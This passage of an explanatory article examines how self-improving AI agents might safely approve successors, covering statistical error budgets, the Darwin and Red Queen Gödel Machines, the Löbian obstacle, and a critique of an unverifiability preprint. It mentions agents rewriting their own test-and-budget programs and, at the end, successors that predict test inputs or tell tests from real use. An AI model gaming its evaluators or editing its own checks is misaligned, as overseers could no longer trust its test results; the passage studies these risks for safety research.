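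In simulated chains with noisier evidence, the budget reduced the share of chains with a bad acceptance from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all of the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and the chains ended with lower scores because they also rejected more improvements. Each test could use at most 512 observations. For one fairly small improvement, the chance of passing the test fell from 29% with a constant 5% allowance to 4.6% at the tenth attempt under the budget and 1% at the fortieth. No other test limited to 512 observations could have raised the chance at the fortieth attempt above about 4% under the budget.

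If the length of its tests is limited, the machine is certain to stop accepting changes eventually. Suppose each observation is +1 or −1 and no test uses more than N of them. A real improvement can make a given result at most 2ᴺ times as likely as it would be without one, so attempt k succeeds with a probability of at most 2ᴺ times its allowance. Since the allowances have a finite sum, the expected number of accepted changes is also finite, which rules out accepting changes forever. With 512 observations, the bound is far too large to predict when the machine will stop. Still, an agent with a fixed limit on testing ends up like the last agent in a telomere chain, unable to approve another successor. It can avoid this by letting its tests get longer.

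The agent must also be prevented from rewriting the program that runs the tests and tracks the budget, and any change to that program needs a separate justification. This resembles the hardcoded test for new verifiers that Yudkowsky suggested in 2004, and it has the same drawback.

A less strict budget limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss, instead of the chance that any change does. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) use this kind of budget in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, and their method relaxes its standard as the number of accepted changes grows. In tests on question answering and programming, about 3% of accepted changes were no improvement, compared with about 46% when the agent kept any change with a higher score. The method also raises the standard for trials that reuse old test questions, because an agent can fit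 itself to questions it has already seen. This kind of guarantee suits cases where a bad change is easy to make up for later. If 5% of 1,000 accepted changes are bad, the chain contains 50 bad changes, so a chain that can't survive even one needs the stricter budget.

### Darwin and Red Queen Gödel Machines

Other systems judge changes by their test results without any overall limit on errors. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), for example, proposed that a system judge an improvement by its observed effect on performance.

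The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, chooses some of them as parents, and tests their modified offspring on programming tasks. A bad version doesn't end the search, because the machine can go back to an older one. The product rule therefore applies only to damage that going back can't undo. The agent can't modify the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

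*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) points out that a version's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. A related design, the Huxley Gödel Machine, therefore chooses parents by the combined success rate of all their descendants. In a chain of agents, a successor can pass its own test and still have descendants that do badly.

The Red Queen machine also lets the evaluator change. In each phase of the search, one evaluator grades every new agent. At the end of the phase, another evaluator can replace it by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with trusted answers. When this happens, the machine deletes the old evaluator's grades. On a set of programming problems, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks it hadn't seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search whose evaluator never changed.

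If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, replacing one evaluator with another can lower true accuracy by up to 2η. If η is 1 percentage point, this bound alone would allow ten replacements to lower it by 20 points. Comparing the evaluators exactly on the whole set of examples prevents this loss, but only for accuracy on those examples.

The experiments also showed a shared error. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted papers written by AI at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of papers written by people. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier one had accepted. They could do this because they had human papers for comparison and knew which papers AI had written. An agent without such an outside reference would only have seen its papers getting better reviews.

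The team considers the work preliminary, according to *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's summary for general readers. Neither the Darwin nor the Red Queen design limits the probability that an accepted version will do harm in situations the tests don't cover.

### Whether the obstacle matters without proofs

Löb's theorem doesn't directly restrict an agent that accepts successors based on tests. Fallenstein and Soares still think many features of their analysis will probably have counterparts in systems that don't use formal proofs. As evidence, they cite Christiano's probabilistic logic, where the procrastination paradox reappeared. This supports their claim for agents that reason in advance about what they will later believe, but it is weaker evidence about agents that only compare test scores.

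Christiano doubts that the problem needs special attention. In an Arbital essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers an agent that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do. The value of building a particular successor is one of those quantities, so the agent won't consistently overestimate or underestimate it. A separate method for approving successors would then help only if it improved the agent's predictions. He adds that people trust themselves because they have seen how reliable they are, not because of an axiom, and that they treat their own judgments as evidence that new facts can override.

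He also thinks there are far fewer generations than talk of billions of rewrites suggests. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then it could redo the earlier work on its own design. Failures of related changes are highly correlated, so splitting one change into many small ones doesn't multiply the risk. Earlier versions can also watch later ones at work.

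A shorter chain helps, but each step must still be reliable. If each generation has an independent 1% risk of failing, the chance that all 20 succeed is only about 82%. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises this to 98%.

In the reply *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein accepts that ten or twenty watched improvements would probably go well if the first agent had the right values, reasoned as well as people do, and had a design its makers understood. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone could justifiably be confident of having built such an agent. Tests can miss bad reasoning that is rare or occurs only in situations no one has tried. For example, an agent that fails in one case out of 10,000 has about a 75% chance of getting through 2,900 random trials without failing. Fallenstein therefore expects an agent to use uncertain reasoning to find good designs, and something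 close to formal proof for steps where a mistake would be catastrophic.

A comment on the reply describes a compromise used in the theorem prover Milawa, which can replace its proof checker after proving that the new one accepts only what the old one would have accepted. Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because a fixed outer program makes every replacement, so no checker has to approve the next replacement by itself. The comment suggests this arrangement for tools that help programmers, but calls it very problematic for an agent that acts in the world and might need to change its whole architecture.

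The strongest claim that the problem persists comes from Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. It argues that replacing exact verification with testing, time limits or supervision by other AI systems only moves the obstruction elsewhere. One of its main theorems states that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety will survive the next self-modification. The preprint concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

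The theorem follows from Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have that property or none do. This limit is different from Löb's. A parent doesn't have to judge every possible program, because it can reject any successor it can't prove safe. The Löbian obstacle is troublesome because it affects even a successor that the parent chose for its simplicity.

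The conclusion about unchanging systems doesn't follow either, because a single proof can cover programs whose behavior never stops changing. Suppose each program in a series answers one more question than the last, but all of them check a pair of numbers by multiplying them before writing the pair to the registers. One proof can show that none of these programs ever writes a wrong pair.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about testing has a similar gap. For any fixed schedule of tests, the preprint constructs a series of programs, each of which behaves correctly on the inputs in its test and wrongly on all others, so every program passes but is unsafe. This proves that passing a finite number of tests never guarantees safety, but an error budget doesn't require a guarantee, since it allows a small chance of error. The construction also requires the test schedule to be fixed in advance. If the parent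 chooses its test inputs at random after freezing the successor, a program that is wrong almost everywhere will almost certainly fail. The argument still applies if a successor can predict which inputs its parent will test, or can tell a test from real use.
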